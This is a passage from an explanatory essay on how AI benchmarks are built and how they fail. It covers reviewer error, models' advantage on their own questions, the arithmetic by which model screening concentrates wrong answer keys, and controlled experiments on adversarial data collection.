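Now suppose another team has 1,000 drafts, 400 of them defective. Its reviewers catch only 200 of the defective drafts and wrongly reject 20 good ones. They also reject 22% of the drafts, but 200 of the 780 questions they release (26%) are defective, ten times as many as in the first benchmark.

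Reviewers also reject drafts for reasons other than errors. Hong and colleagues' annotators removed questions that a reader could answer without the surrounding conversation and questions that only tested whether a comment was sarcastic, even though these questions may have had correct answer keys. Reviewers may also accept a draft too easily when it is fluent and comes with an answer, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments with annotators.

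A second review helps show how much the decision to keep or reject a draft depends on the individual reviewer. For the Chinese comments, another annotator independently judged 200 drafts and agreed with the original decision on 91% of them, with a kappa of about 0.81. That annotator saw only the question, without the first team's interpretation of the comment, so the agreement is fairly good evidence that the reviewers applied a shared standard, but weaker evidence that the standard was strict enough.

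A single decision to accept or reject an item can also hide a difference in quality between the question and its reference answer. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had models write tasks for agents that use live online tools. Annotators judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. The benchmark avoids much of this problem by checking whether the agent made the necessary tool calls and obtained the necessary values, instead of grading its final answer. The team took these requirements from an earlier successful run.

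### What a single draft does not show

A reviewer might correctly approve fifty hotel questions and still end up with a test that covers little besides hotel stays. *YourBench* (2025), a tool for generating custom test sets, found a similar trade-off between validity and variety when comparing models. People rated the validity of about 2,000 questions, and the team measured how varied each model's questions were. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote consistently clear and answerable questions, but many were routine. Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model, wrote more varied questions with slightly lower average validity. A team that chose its generator by how many drafts reviewers accepted would probably choose o3-mini, despite its narrower range.

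Models also repeat themselves in ways that are hard to notice when reading one draft at a time. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 for texts in several languages with relatively little written material, including Aymara and Bemba. Although the prompt asked for a variety of topics, lengths and styles, each model's texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts were so repetitive that any reader would notice, compared with none of Claude's. But finding phrases that recur across texts requires comparing them.

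Even a careful reader of the whole dataset would miss some patterns. Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict WANLI's labels from the second sentence alone. It was right 41.6% of the time, compared with 49.6% on a same-sized sample of MultiNLI and about 33% for random guessing. So WANLI had fewer of the old cues, but it also had some new ones. Words such as "second" and "was" appeared with particular labels more often than they should have, for no obvious reason. Liu and colleagues suspect these patterns came from GPT-3 and the slightly different prompts used for each label.

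### Models tested on their own questions

Many teams test the same models that wrote the questions, or close relatives of them. These models are likely to do well because reviewers mostly keep drafts with correct answer keys, and if the key is correct, the model that wrote it could probably already answer the question. Model screening, by contrast, selects questions that the screening models could not answer.

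Without human review, wrong answer keys can also favor the model that wrote the test. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding and then take each other's tests. To adjust for test difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the group's average, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-made test. Models' ratios were higher on their own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that was average on the human-made mathematics test would therefore appear about 10% better than average on its own.

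To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues changed one element at a time. When a model supplied only the answer keys for human-written mathematics questions, its ratio rose by 0.092. The ratio rose by 0.021 when the model only reworded the questions, and by 0.025 when it only chose what to ask about, with o3-mini rewording and answering the questions in place of people. The effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. Wrong keys had the largest effect because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so reviewers who check the keys should be able to remove much of this advantage.

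Xu and colleagues found that models rank higher when tested on texts they wrote themselves, a bias that does not depend on answer keys. In their main experiment, each of three models wrote 200 texts per language, all three translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote them scored the translations. Every model ranked itself first. To isolate the effect of the texts, they replaced the writer as judge with an independent scoring program. Averaged over four languages, the models still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on their own texts than on the others', in a ranking of three, compared with 0.26 to 0.55 places when the writer was also the judge.

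Choosing the least repetitive texts reduced the bias, which suggests that repeated patterns are part of the cause. Xu and colleagues also report almost no bias in a separate test with English and Korean prompts, languages in which the models write more varied text. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher in both languages, much as it did in Bemba.

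Hong and colleagues' test is useful here because people had reviewed its questions. GPT-5.5 answered 97% of its own questions correctly but only 63% of those written by other models. This gap exaggerates its advantage because its questions were fairly easy for the other seven models too, which averaged 78% on them. It is fairer to compare models on the same writer's questions. By this measure, seven of the eight models scored higher on their own questions than the other models did on average, by between 2 and 37 points. Kimi K2.6 was the exception, scoring 38 points below the others' average. The differences between writers are large enough that Hong and colleagues exclude a model's own questions from its main score.

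Comparisons that ignore difficulty or general ability can mislead in either direction. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) tests whether agents can spot and solve problems unprompted. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.95 and 0.88 at finding the relevant information in two sets written by GPT models, but 0.56 in a set written by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was the only model tested in this comparison, so Claude's set may simply have been harder. Each set also had only 53 samples.

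*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares each model family's average accuracy on questions from its own generator with the average accuracy of all other models, and finds differences of −0.5 for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini and 2.0 for Claude. These small differences don't rule out bias, because a weaker family could have an unfair advantage on its own generator's questions and still score only about as well as the other models.

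*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) adjusts for both problems. Three models wrote 560 questions each, and a regression controlled for the difficulty of each question and the overall ability of each model. It found no significant advantage for any model family on its own questions, and the models ranked in nearly the same order regardless of which generator wrote the questions.

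A model can have a large advantage on tasks written by its own model family even when the average advantage across models is close to zero. In DynamicMCPBench, where several model families wrote the tasks, models did only 0.5 percentage points better on average on tasks from their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others. When Kamiński and colleagues recalculated the ranking without each model's own-family tasks, the order barely changed, except that GLM-5.1 fell from second place to third.

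## A calculation of how screening changes the share of bad instances

Model screening kept the hotel question with the wrong key because the model's correct answer counted as a failure. How common such questions become in a screened set depends on three quantities. Let d be the share of drafts that are defective, s the chance that the in-loop model answers a sound draft correctly, and m the chance that its answer matches the key of a defective draft. A team that keeps only what the model fails will keep a fraction 1 − s of the sound drafts and 1 − m of the defective ones. The defective share of what remains is

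d(1 − m) / [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)(1 − s)]

If a model with s = 80% and m = 5% screens 1,000 drafts, 100 of them defective, it fails 95 of the defective drafts and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Screening keeps the 275 drafts it fails, of which 95 (34.5%) are defective. The defective share is higher with a better model. If s is 95% and m stays the same, only 45 sound drafts survive alongside the same 95 defective ones, so about 68% of the surviving drafts are defective.

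The reason is easier to see in odds. The drafts start with one defective item for every nine sound ones, and screening multiplies those odds by (1 − m)/(1 − s), which is 4.75 for the weaker model and 19 for the stronger one. This factor grows without limit as s approaches 100%, because the model then fails almost no sound items but still fails most of the defective ones.

A reviewer who then catches 70% of the defects and passes every sound item leaves about 28 defective items beside the 180 sound ones in the first case, a defective share of about 14%. In the second case the share is 39%. Had the same reviewer checked the unscreened drafts, the share would have been 3.2%. The reviewer would have to catch 79% of the defects in the first case and 95% in the second to get back to the original 10%.

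Builders rarely know s or m, but they often report f, the share of drafts that survived screening. Screening can multiply the defective share by at most 1/f. Slightly under a fifth of the attempts logged for Humanity's Last Exam got past the models, so a defective share of 5% could have risen to roughly 27% before any human review.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula is exact for any set of drafts, as long as s and m are averages over that set, but the values used here are assumptions. The least certain is that m is small. A model will seldom match a wrong numerical key by chance, but other defective keys are easier to match. If a prompt has two natural readings, m may be near 50%. If a cue gives the key away, or the in-loop model wrote the key, m may be higher than s, and screening then lowers the defective share.

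| In-loop model, with 100 defective and 900 sound drafts | Defective survivors | Sound survivors | Defective share | Share after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 900 | 10% | 3.2% |
| s = 80%, m = 5% | 95 | 180 | 34.5% | 14% |
| s = 95%, m = 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 39% |
| s = 80%, m = 50% (two readings) | 50 | 180 | 22% | 8% |
| s = 80%, m = 90% (cue or shared mistake) | 10 | 180 | 5% | 1.6% |

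So screening collects wrong keys and overly strict graders, while it tends to remove cues and lenient graders.

If drafts were screened against two models, each with s = 80% and m = 5%, and the models failed independently, only 36 sound drafts would remain and over 70% of the set would be defective. Real models tend to fail the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

The example also assumes a better reviewer than real ones. Defects that survive screening may look like ordinary difficulty, so the catch rate could be below 70%, and real reviewers also reject some good questions. If the example's reviewer rejected a fifth of the good questions, the first case would end at 16.5%. In an adversarial loop, d can also rise, because a writer who keeps rewording a question until the model fails may introduce a fault.

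### The effect measured

Image classification allows a direct test because people have relabelled all 50,000 photos in the validation set of ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model names the object in a picture. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran hundreds of screens on these photos and counted the wrong labels among the photos each screen kept. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of the whole set, 28% of the photos that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 photos that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong.

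The single classifier failed about a quarter of the photos. From these figures, the formula gives an s of about 80% and an m of about 37%. That m is far above the 5% in the worked example, probably because the classifier had learned from labels with similar mistakes. A smaller m would have made the enrichment stronger.

Of the photos that all 66 classifiers failed, only 11% showed a single object with a correct label, which is the kind of hard photo a builder wants. Guo also ranked the photos by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label, a common way to find label errors, and took the same number from the bottom. Of those, 58% had wrong labels. A strict screen therefore picks out label errors about as well as a method designed to find them, but the builder keeps the photos it selects.

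Careful selection after screening can reverse the rise in the share of bad instances. ImageNet-A is a published set of photos that a classifier had gotten wrong. After the screen, people picked out clear pictures of single objects, and Guo found that wrong labels were no more common in the set than in ImageNet as a whole.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) provides a smaller piece of evidence from text. It used a large model to estimate the probability of the recorded labels in SST-2, a sentiment test. Of the 136 examples whose label had a probability below about 5%, 67% were mislabelled, as were 75% of the 45 examples below about 0.7%.

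### The ceiling on scores

Suppose that a fraction r of the released items is defective. A model with accuracy a on the sound items, which matches a defective key with probability m, will have an observed accuracy of

(1 − r)a + rm

Here m is for the model taking the test, so it may differ from the in-loop model's m. Even a model with a = 100% has an expected score of only 1 − r(1 − m). For m = 5%, this ceiling is about 67% in the first worked example, 87% after the review, and 35% with the stronger in-loop model and no review. Models that level off at 67% may therefore have reached the ceiling, even if the last third of the questions seems extremely hard. A model that scores 60% on the first set answers about 89% of the sound questions correctly. A score well above the ceiling would be suspicious, because a model can only get there by reproducing wrong keys.

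Repairing the defective items should raise a score by r(a − m) if the repaired items are about as hard as the rest. In *HLE-Verified*, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised Humanity's Last Exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

### When rankings survive

The observed gap between two models is

(1 − r)(a₁ − a₂) + r(m₁ − m₂)

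If both models match defective keys equally often, the second term is zero and the better model stays ahead on average, but its lead shrinks. With r = 34.5%, a 10-point lead becomes 6.5 points, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 2.3 times as many questions.

The weaker model can score higher overall if it matches more of the defective keys than the stronger one. At r = 34.5%, it would need to match 9.5 percentage points more of them to cancel a 5-point disadvantage on the sound items. At r = 5%, it would need to match 95 points more, which is close to impossible. Biased errors are therefore unlikely to reverse the ranking on a fairly clean set, but they may do so on a heavily screened one. *HLE-Verified* similarly notes that flaws concentrated in particular fields or styles of reasoning can favour some model families over others.

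Real test sets differ in how much bad labels affect model rankings. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* (2021) found that the small image classifier ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50, when scored on corrected labels, if the prevalence of originally mislabelled ImageNet photos rose by 6%. On part of ImageNet-Hard, another set of photos that a model had got wrong, Guo rescored models against what people saw in each picture, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

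*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, differ by less than the errors in the tests. Correcting those errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes would. The errors seem to have made the order less reliable without favouring any particular agent.

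BenchMarker is a tool that checks multiple-choice benchmarks for writing flaws. The review *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that removing flawed questions changed model rankings more than removing questions at random did. This suggests that the flaws distorted the rankings but doesn't prove it, because the remaining questions may also have differed from those removed in content or difficulty.

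### Reviewing only what models fail

To save time, many teams recheck only the questions that models got wrong. This finds the undeserved failures but leaves the undeserved passes, and it can make a score less accurate than it would be without any review.

A hypothetical benchmark has 800 sound items, 100 items whose graders reject every correct response, and 100 whose graders accept anything. A model that answers half of the sound items correctly passes 400 of them, none of the items with strict graders, and all 100 with lenient graders. It scores 500 out of 1,000, or 50%, which happens to equal its accuracy on the sound items.

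Reviewers now check its 500 failures and remove the 100 items with strict graders. The score rises to 500 out of 900, or 55.6%, because the two kinds of error had been cancelling out and the review removed only one. Checking the passes as well would remove another 100 items and bring the score back to 50%, or 400 out of 800.

Screening can also bias comparisons between models. If reviewers recheck only the items that one model failed, they remove most of that model's undeserved failures but leave a competitor's undeserved failures on any item the first model passed. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues relied largely on GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, so using it to compare that model with others could introduce this bias.

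Benchmark builders often use model failures to decide which questions to check. Stump and colleagues describe three audit stages for the Leipzig mathematics questions. The first two covered every question, and the last sent only the questions that no model had solved back to their authors. For *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on Islamic scholarship, low scores from two leading models were one of three signals that sent an item to experts. The experts corrected 112 items and left 350 as they were. That is a good yield for the effort, but checking low scores won't catch a wrong answer in the key if the models give the same wrong answer, because they are then marked correct.

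*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, had experts review the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and the 20 that all 21 models answered correctly. It checked the easy questions because they may not separate models, but the same check could also reveal cues and shared mistakes. A random sample of passed items would be better, since it would also allow an estimate of how many undeserved passes remain.

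Economists face the same choice when they use a language model to label records. In one example, a model marked 26 of 1,000 job postings as remote work, and researchers argued that only those 26 needed checking. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) replies that this is enough if the model's errors are false alarms, but useless if they are misses. In its own LinkedIn data, removing the misses removed all of the bias, while removing the false alarms removed none. Researchers can't tell which kind of error they have without reading some of the unflagged records.

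### One label each, or several

A team with a fixed labelling budget also has to choose between more items and more labels per item. Most benchmarks collect several labels for each item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that when the aim is the common one of finding out which of two models is more accurate on a yes-or-no task, a large enough budget is best spent on one label each for as many items as possible.

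Let q be the chance that a single label is right and ε the true difference in accuracy between the models. The expected difference on the test is (2q − 1)ε, because a wrong label gives the point to the wrong model whenever the two disagree. If q = 80%, that is 0.6ε. A majority of three such labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the expected difference by a factor of 1.32, to 0.79ε. But the same budget now covers only a third as many items, so the random error grows by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which outweighs the gain. This is true for other values of q as well, because using three labels multiplies the expected difference by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which never exceeds 1.5.

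If two models have true accuracies of 75% and 70% and 1,500 labels are available, a rough calculation can compare two ways of using the labels. Assuming the models' errors are independent, the better model comes out ahead about 97% of the time with one label on each of 1,500 items, and about 92% of the time with three labels on each of 500 items. The full proof also covers larger panels of labellers. It applies only to sufficiently large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also searched more than four billion combinations of values and found single labels consistently best.

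The result requires labels to be right more often than not and annotators' errors on an item to be independent. Labels must also be at least as accurate on the items that only the better model gets right as on those that only the worse model gets right, and the difference in accuracy between these two groups must stay within a limit. Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for teams that need a model's exact accuracy and for cases where unlabelled items are expensive. They leave tasks with more than two possible answers as an open problem.

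Screening can break these conditions. The simplest problem is the effort of writing questions, since one that takes an expert days to write is worth checking several times. Screening may also leave more wrong labels than right ones. If 68% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, 2q − 1 is −0.36, and the worse model will score higher on average.

Even when fewer labels are wrong, screening can bias the label errors against the better model. Suppose the in-loop model is one of the two models being compared. Of the items it got right, screening has removed those with correct labels and kept those with wrong ones. If the model gives the same answers again, it will score zero, and every item it truly gets right will have a wrong label. Dorner and Hardt note that extra labels can restore the correct order when errors are biased against the better model. It therefore makes sense to collect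 new labels for the remaining items after screening, because those labels have not been selected for being wrong.

### Hardt on rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, one of the two researchers behind that proof, has since argued more broadly that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models rather than the evaluation of any one of them. He makes this case in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), published in October. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them broken but fixable.

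The evidence comes mostly from image classification. In an earlier essay with the same title as the book, published on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' website, Hardt points out that models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny pictures. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, and when they trained the main models on it from scratch, the order was again the same. Accuracy, however, did not carry over even between similar datasets.

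This fits the arithmetic above when models match defective keys at similar rates. It does not help a regulator who uses a fixed score as a threshold, because a ceiling of 67% changes which models pass even if their ranking stays the same.

Hardt is also more doubtful about rankings of language models. The models' training data differ in ways that outsiders can't control, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many language model benchmarks also combine scores from numerous tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order at the top.

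## Controlled experiments with a model in the loop

The screening formula starts with a fixed set of drafts, but writers also react to the model, so a model in the loop changes which questions people write as well as which ones the team keeps. An audit can't separate these effects. It may show that 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, but not what the share would have been if the same people had written without a model. To find out, researchers have to run both procedures side by side, preferably assigning writers to them at random.

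Most of the experiments below date from 2020 to 2022 and used crowdworkers. The models in the loop were small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which researchers trained further for a single task, such as finding an answer in a paragraph. Current models are much stronger, so the exact numbers are out of date. The experiments still show how people behave when they try to write examples that a model will get wrong, and what kind of test this produces.

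### The dispute over adversarial test sets

By 2021, the adversarial loop had become a popular way to build tests that models couldn't already pass. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that it didn't address the older tests' flaws. In their view, a test made up of examples that one model got wrong measures that model's weaknesses, which may have little to do with the task.

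Part of the objection is that the test stops covering what the in-loop model already does well. If that model handles dates well, for example, questions about dates disappear from the test, even though understanding a paragraph often requires understanding its dates. A later model could then be bad at dates without losing any points.

Keeping only the questions that one model got wrong also distorts rankings. Suppose that models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a team keeps only the 100 that A got wrong. A now scores zero. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B gets about 90 of the 100 right. If half of B's mistakes are on questions that A also got wrong, B gets 50 right. Either way, two equally good models get very different scores. Bowman and Dahl point out that researchers could exploit this by training a new model on entirely different text from the in-loop model's,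 so that the two would make different mistakes.

They did see a use for occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. For routine measurement, they preferred ordinary test sets with better design, more careful labelling and enough questions to detect small differences.

Kiela and colleagues published their paper on Dynabench, the platform for adversarial collection, in the same month. It discusses much the same objection, though not as a direct reply. They agree that writers may concentrate too much on one model's weak points. They propose to keep changing the model over many rounds, to put several models with different designs in the loop at once, and to test new models on all earlier rounds as well as on good ordinary test sets. They argue that, in the long run, writers will find and exploit whatever bias each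 model has, and later models will learn to overcome it.

They concede that this can't account for models that don't exist yet. They assume that a varied group of fairly good models is a reasonable stand-in for future ones, but say they can't guarantee it. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, because it depends on how much the model used to build a test set affects the result, and on whether changing the model removes that effect.

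### Questions written against three models

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) repeated the procedure behind SQuAD with a model in the loop. Workers had to keep trying questions until the model's answer differed enough from their own. The study collected 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF, which had an older design, then BERT, then RoBERTa. Workers earned $2 for a task of up to five questions that beat the model.

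| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answers on SQuAD | 65.5% | 82.7% | 86.9% |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Average time per task | 9.2 minutes | 12.0 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Questions that other people could answer | 88.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Exact answers by the same model after retraining | 11.6% | 18.9% | 16.1% |

A question counted as answerable if at least one of three other workers gave an answer that matched the writer's. Among questions that beat the model, the share that were answerable fell as the in-loop model got stronger, apparently because fewer answerable questions beat it while the number of unanswerable ones per attempt stayed about the same. About 12% of the questions that beat BiDAF were unanswerable, and 59.4% of attempts beat it, so roughly 7% of all attempts were unanswerable questions that beat the model. The same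 calculation gives about 7% for BERT and 8% for RoBERTa.

Writers seem to have produced faulty questions at nearly the same rate whichever model they faced, but fewer sound questions remained when the model was stronger. The screening formula predicts this pattern. The team removed all the "unanswerable" questions from the test sets, although some were probably just hard.

The last row of the table is a simple check on how much a question's difficulty depends on one model. Each in-loop model scored zero, by construction, on the questions written against it. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained copies answered between 12% and 19% of the questions exactly right. That much of the apparent difficulty came from chance variation in a single training run, and Bartolo and colleagues suggest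 using several models in the loop to reduce it.

Rankings also moved in the direction Bowman and Dahl predicted. When BERT and RoBERTa had both trained on SQuAD and all three new sets, they scored nearly the same on SQuAD, at 87.2 and 86.9 on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the answer key. But each model did slightly worse than the other on the questions written against it. RoBERTa led by 65.1 to 62.2 on the questions written against BERT, and BERT led by 54.2 to 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

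The content of the questions depended on the model too. In samples of 100, 11% of the questions written against BiDAF asked for a comparison, but only 1% of those written against BERT and 3% of those written against RoBERTa. BiDAF was probably worse at comparisons, so people writing against it had more reason to ask for them.

Other results are more encouraging for the adversarial approach. The passage stated the answer almost word for word in 57% of the sampled SQuAD questions, compared with 8% of those written against BiDAF, so writers did go beyond simple matching when working against a model. Training on questions written against one model also helped with questions written against another, so the questions did not depend only on one model's quirks. RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the questions written against it after training on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions. It scored 39.9 after training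 on the same number written against BiDAF, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written against RoBERTa.

### A randomised trial of adversarial writing

*Beat the AI* used SQuAD as its example of questions written without a model, but different workers had written those questions several years earlier. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) made a better-controlled comparison. Of the 984 crowdworkers who took part, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to fool BERT, to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write without a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage.

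All workers earned $0.75 per passage. Those who worked with a model in the loop earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so fooling it every time would double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The team then built three matched sets of questions. For each passage on which a worker had fooled BERT, they took the questions that fooled it, an equal number chosen at random from those written by the worker trying to fool it, and an equal number written by a worker without a model. Comparing the sets can separate the effect of *trying* to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeed.

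Workers' attempts to fool BERT made surprisingly little difference to how hard their questions were. A RoBERTa model trained only on older questions matched the answer key exactly on 32.7% of the ordinary questions and 28.6% of the random sample of adversarial ones. It matched the key on only 7.3% of the questions that had fooled BERT, although RoBERTa had not been in the loop. Most of the difficulty therefore came from selecting the questions that fooled BERT. Wrong answer keys may account for some of it, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and the selection would have included questions that BERT answered correctly but whose keys were wrong.

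The presence of a model had a clearer effect on what people asked about:

| Questions in each set of 1,130 | No model | Trying to fool BERT | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When" questions | 148 | 103 | 50 |
| "Who" questions | 220 | 182 | 159 |

Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates and names, and that workers noticed this and moved on to other subjects. Selection then removed more of the questions about dates and names. This is the loss of coverage that Bowman and Dahl had described, and it happened within a single round. Some workers also looked for tricks. One asked for the number one digit less than the largest number in the passage, although the instructions ruled out questions about how the passage was put together. The checkers removed most of these questions, but some are still in the data.

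The trial mainly measured how well models performed after training on each set. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, for example, gained 9.1 points on the *Beat the AI* questions written against RoBERTa. But on 12 other reading tests, most of which had not involved a model, models usually did better after training on ordinary questions. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

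Within the adversarial data, randomly chosen questions were usually better for training than questions the model had answered incorrectly. BERT's exact-match score on SQuAD was 56.4% after training on ordinary questions, 51.9% on the random adversarial sample and 42.6% on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Adding the older training questions to each set reduced the disadvantage on several tests.

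These results bear on test sets only indirectly. If training on a set of questions prepares a model badly for ordinary reading, the set probably has an unusual mix of questions, and so would a test drawn from it. The trial also doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the bonus, since only workers who faced a model could earn one. The same model might have had a different effect if the bonus had rewarded variety.

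### The penalty for the in-loop model

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the concern about rankings more directly. They filtered existing test questions automatically because hiring people to write questions against many different models would have been expensive. They used each of eighteen models in turn as the in-loop model on four datasets, including SNLI, then evaluated all eighteen on each of the resulting tests.

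The filtering program, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the in-loop model's internal representations of the examples. It removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on the rest. The examples that remain are those whose answers are hard to predict from the model's representations. To reduce the effect of chance, the team averaged results over three training runs and three filtering runs for each model.

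Filtering with a stronger model produced tests that were harder for nearly every model tested. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where random guessing would give about 33%.

A model's rank usually fell by several places on the test it had helped to filter, and it never rose. This happened even though the copy that took the test had trained separately from the copy used as a filter. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model had done the filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that close scores explain part of this instability. If all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers are enough to move a model several places. That makes the ranking less reliable without necessarily favouring any model. The in-loop model's fall is harder to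 explain by chance because it is consistently in one direction.

The filter also kept examples that people disagreed on. Five workers had labelled each example in SNLI and MultiNLI, and their agreement was lower in the sets filtered with stronger models. Agreement was consistently high on the examples that the filter removed in its first pass. The surviving examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment didn't measure how many were of each kind.

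Low agreement is a problem for part of Dynabench's remedy. Phang and colleagues think a mixed group of in-loop models might spread the penalty more fairly, but they don't expect it to help with disputed labels, because every strong model they tried favored examples with them.

Phang and colleagues had less evidence about tests that people had written against a model. In the second and third rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, most models scored about as well as random guessing, but RoBERTa, which had been in the loop, scored markedly below that. Kiela and colleagues had concluded from the same dataset that results did not differ dramatically between models, so dependence on the in-loop model was not necessarily a big problem yet. Both readings are defensible, because the questions were hard for almost every model and hardest for the one the writers had been trying to fool. A builder who reports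 only the in-loop model's score will therefore make a test look harder than it is.

### Changing the model for twenty rounds

The trial by Kaushik and colleagues covered one round, but Dynabench's defence depends on many rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds under three conditions. Some workers wrote with no model, some against a fixed model, and some against a model that the team retrained after each round on all the data collected so far. More than 100 people wrote in each condition, and nobody wrote in more than one.

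The team used only ten passages so that it could study the effect of 20 rounds without taking years. The task was a simpler version of SNLI's, deciding whether a sentence must be true given the passage. In each condition, workers wrote 550 sentences per round, or 11,000 over the 20 rounds. At least three other people labelled each sentence. The team kept a sentence only if all three agreed or, after two more labels, four of the five did.

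The team trained a model on the data from each condition and tested it on about 1,000 sentences that researchers had written without a model in the loop. For the first four rounds, ordinary writing gave the best results. By round 20, the model trained against a changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary writing, and it also did significantly better than the one trained against a fixed opponent. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

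The sentences people wrote support the argument for changing the model. Those written against a fixed model were slightly more alike than ordinary ones, while those written against a changing model were less alike, longer, and more varied in vocabulary. In Kaushik and colleagues' trial, writers had abandoned topics that the model was good at. Over 20 rounds, retraining removed the easy ways to fool the model, and writers had to find new ones.

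This is the best experimental evidence for Dynabench's side, but the advantage held for new sentences about the same ten passages and not on two established test sets with other texts, where all three conditions gave about the same accuracy. The experiment also measured how useful the sentences were for training rather than for testing. A good training set may include many odd cases as long as the model learns from them, but a test set has to include them in a sensible proportion.

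Wallace and colleagues also report that they discarded 30% of the sentences written without a model after checking the labels, compared with 35% of those written against the fixed model and 37% of those written against the changing one. Sentences that failed to fool the model went through the same check, so these figures come before any selection for fooling it. The share of disputed sentences therefore rises when people write against a model, and screening starts from a worse set. Some of the increase may reflect harder sentences.

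*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) presents a mathematical model of benchmarking over many rounds. In each round, developers produce a classifier that is wrong on a fraction ε of the current data. Annotators then find all of its mistakes, and the organisers mix these into the data for the next round. Real annotators could not find every mistake, so any limit that appears under these assumptions should apply in practice too.

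Three rounds reduce the error substantially. A majority vote of the three resulting classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, which happens in roughly a fraction ε² of cases because each classifier after the first has trained on its predecessors' mistakes. If ε is 10%, the error falls to the order of 1%, provided the starting data are close enough to the real task. Shirali and colleagues proved that for some tasks, further rounds never reduce the error below the order of ε², because new classifiers can lose what earlier ones had learned.

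This is a worst case, so it doesn't contradict Wallace and colleagues' steady gains over 20 rounds, but it does mean that more rounds won't necessarily remove biases. Shirali and colleagues found that a more complicated arrangement, in which several loops feed into another, reaches an error of about ε³, though it would take much more organisation to run.

The result is worse when some labels are wrong. Annotators looking for a model's mistakes keep finding mislabelled examples. The screening formula applies again in each round, so more of these examples are added until the data represent the labelling errors more than the task. A team that changes its in-loop model may avoid one model's quirks but still end up with bad labels, unless it checks the labels independently in every round.

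### Hard questions without an in-loop model

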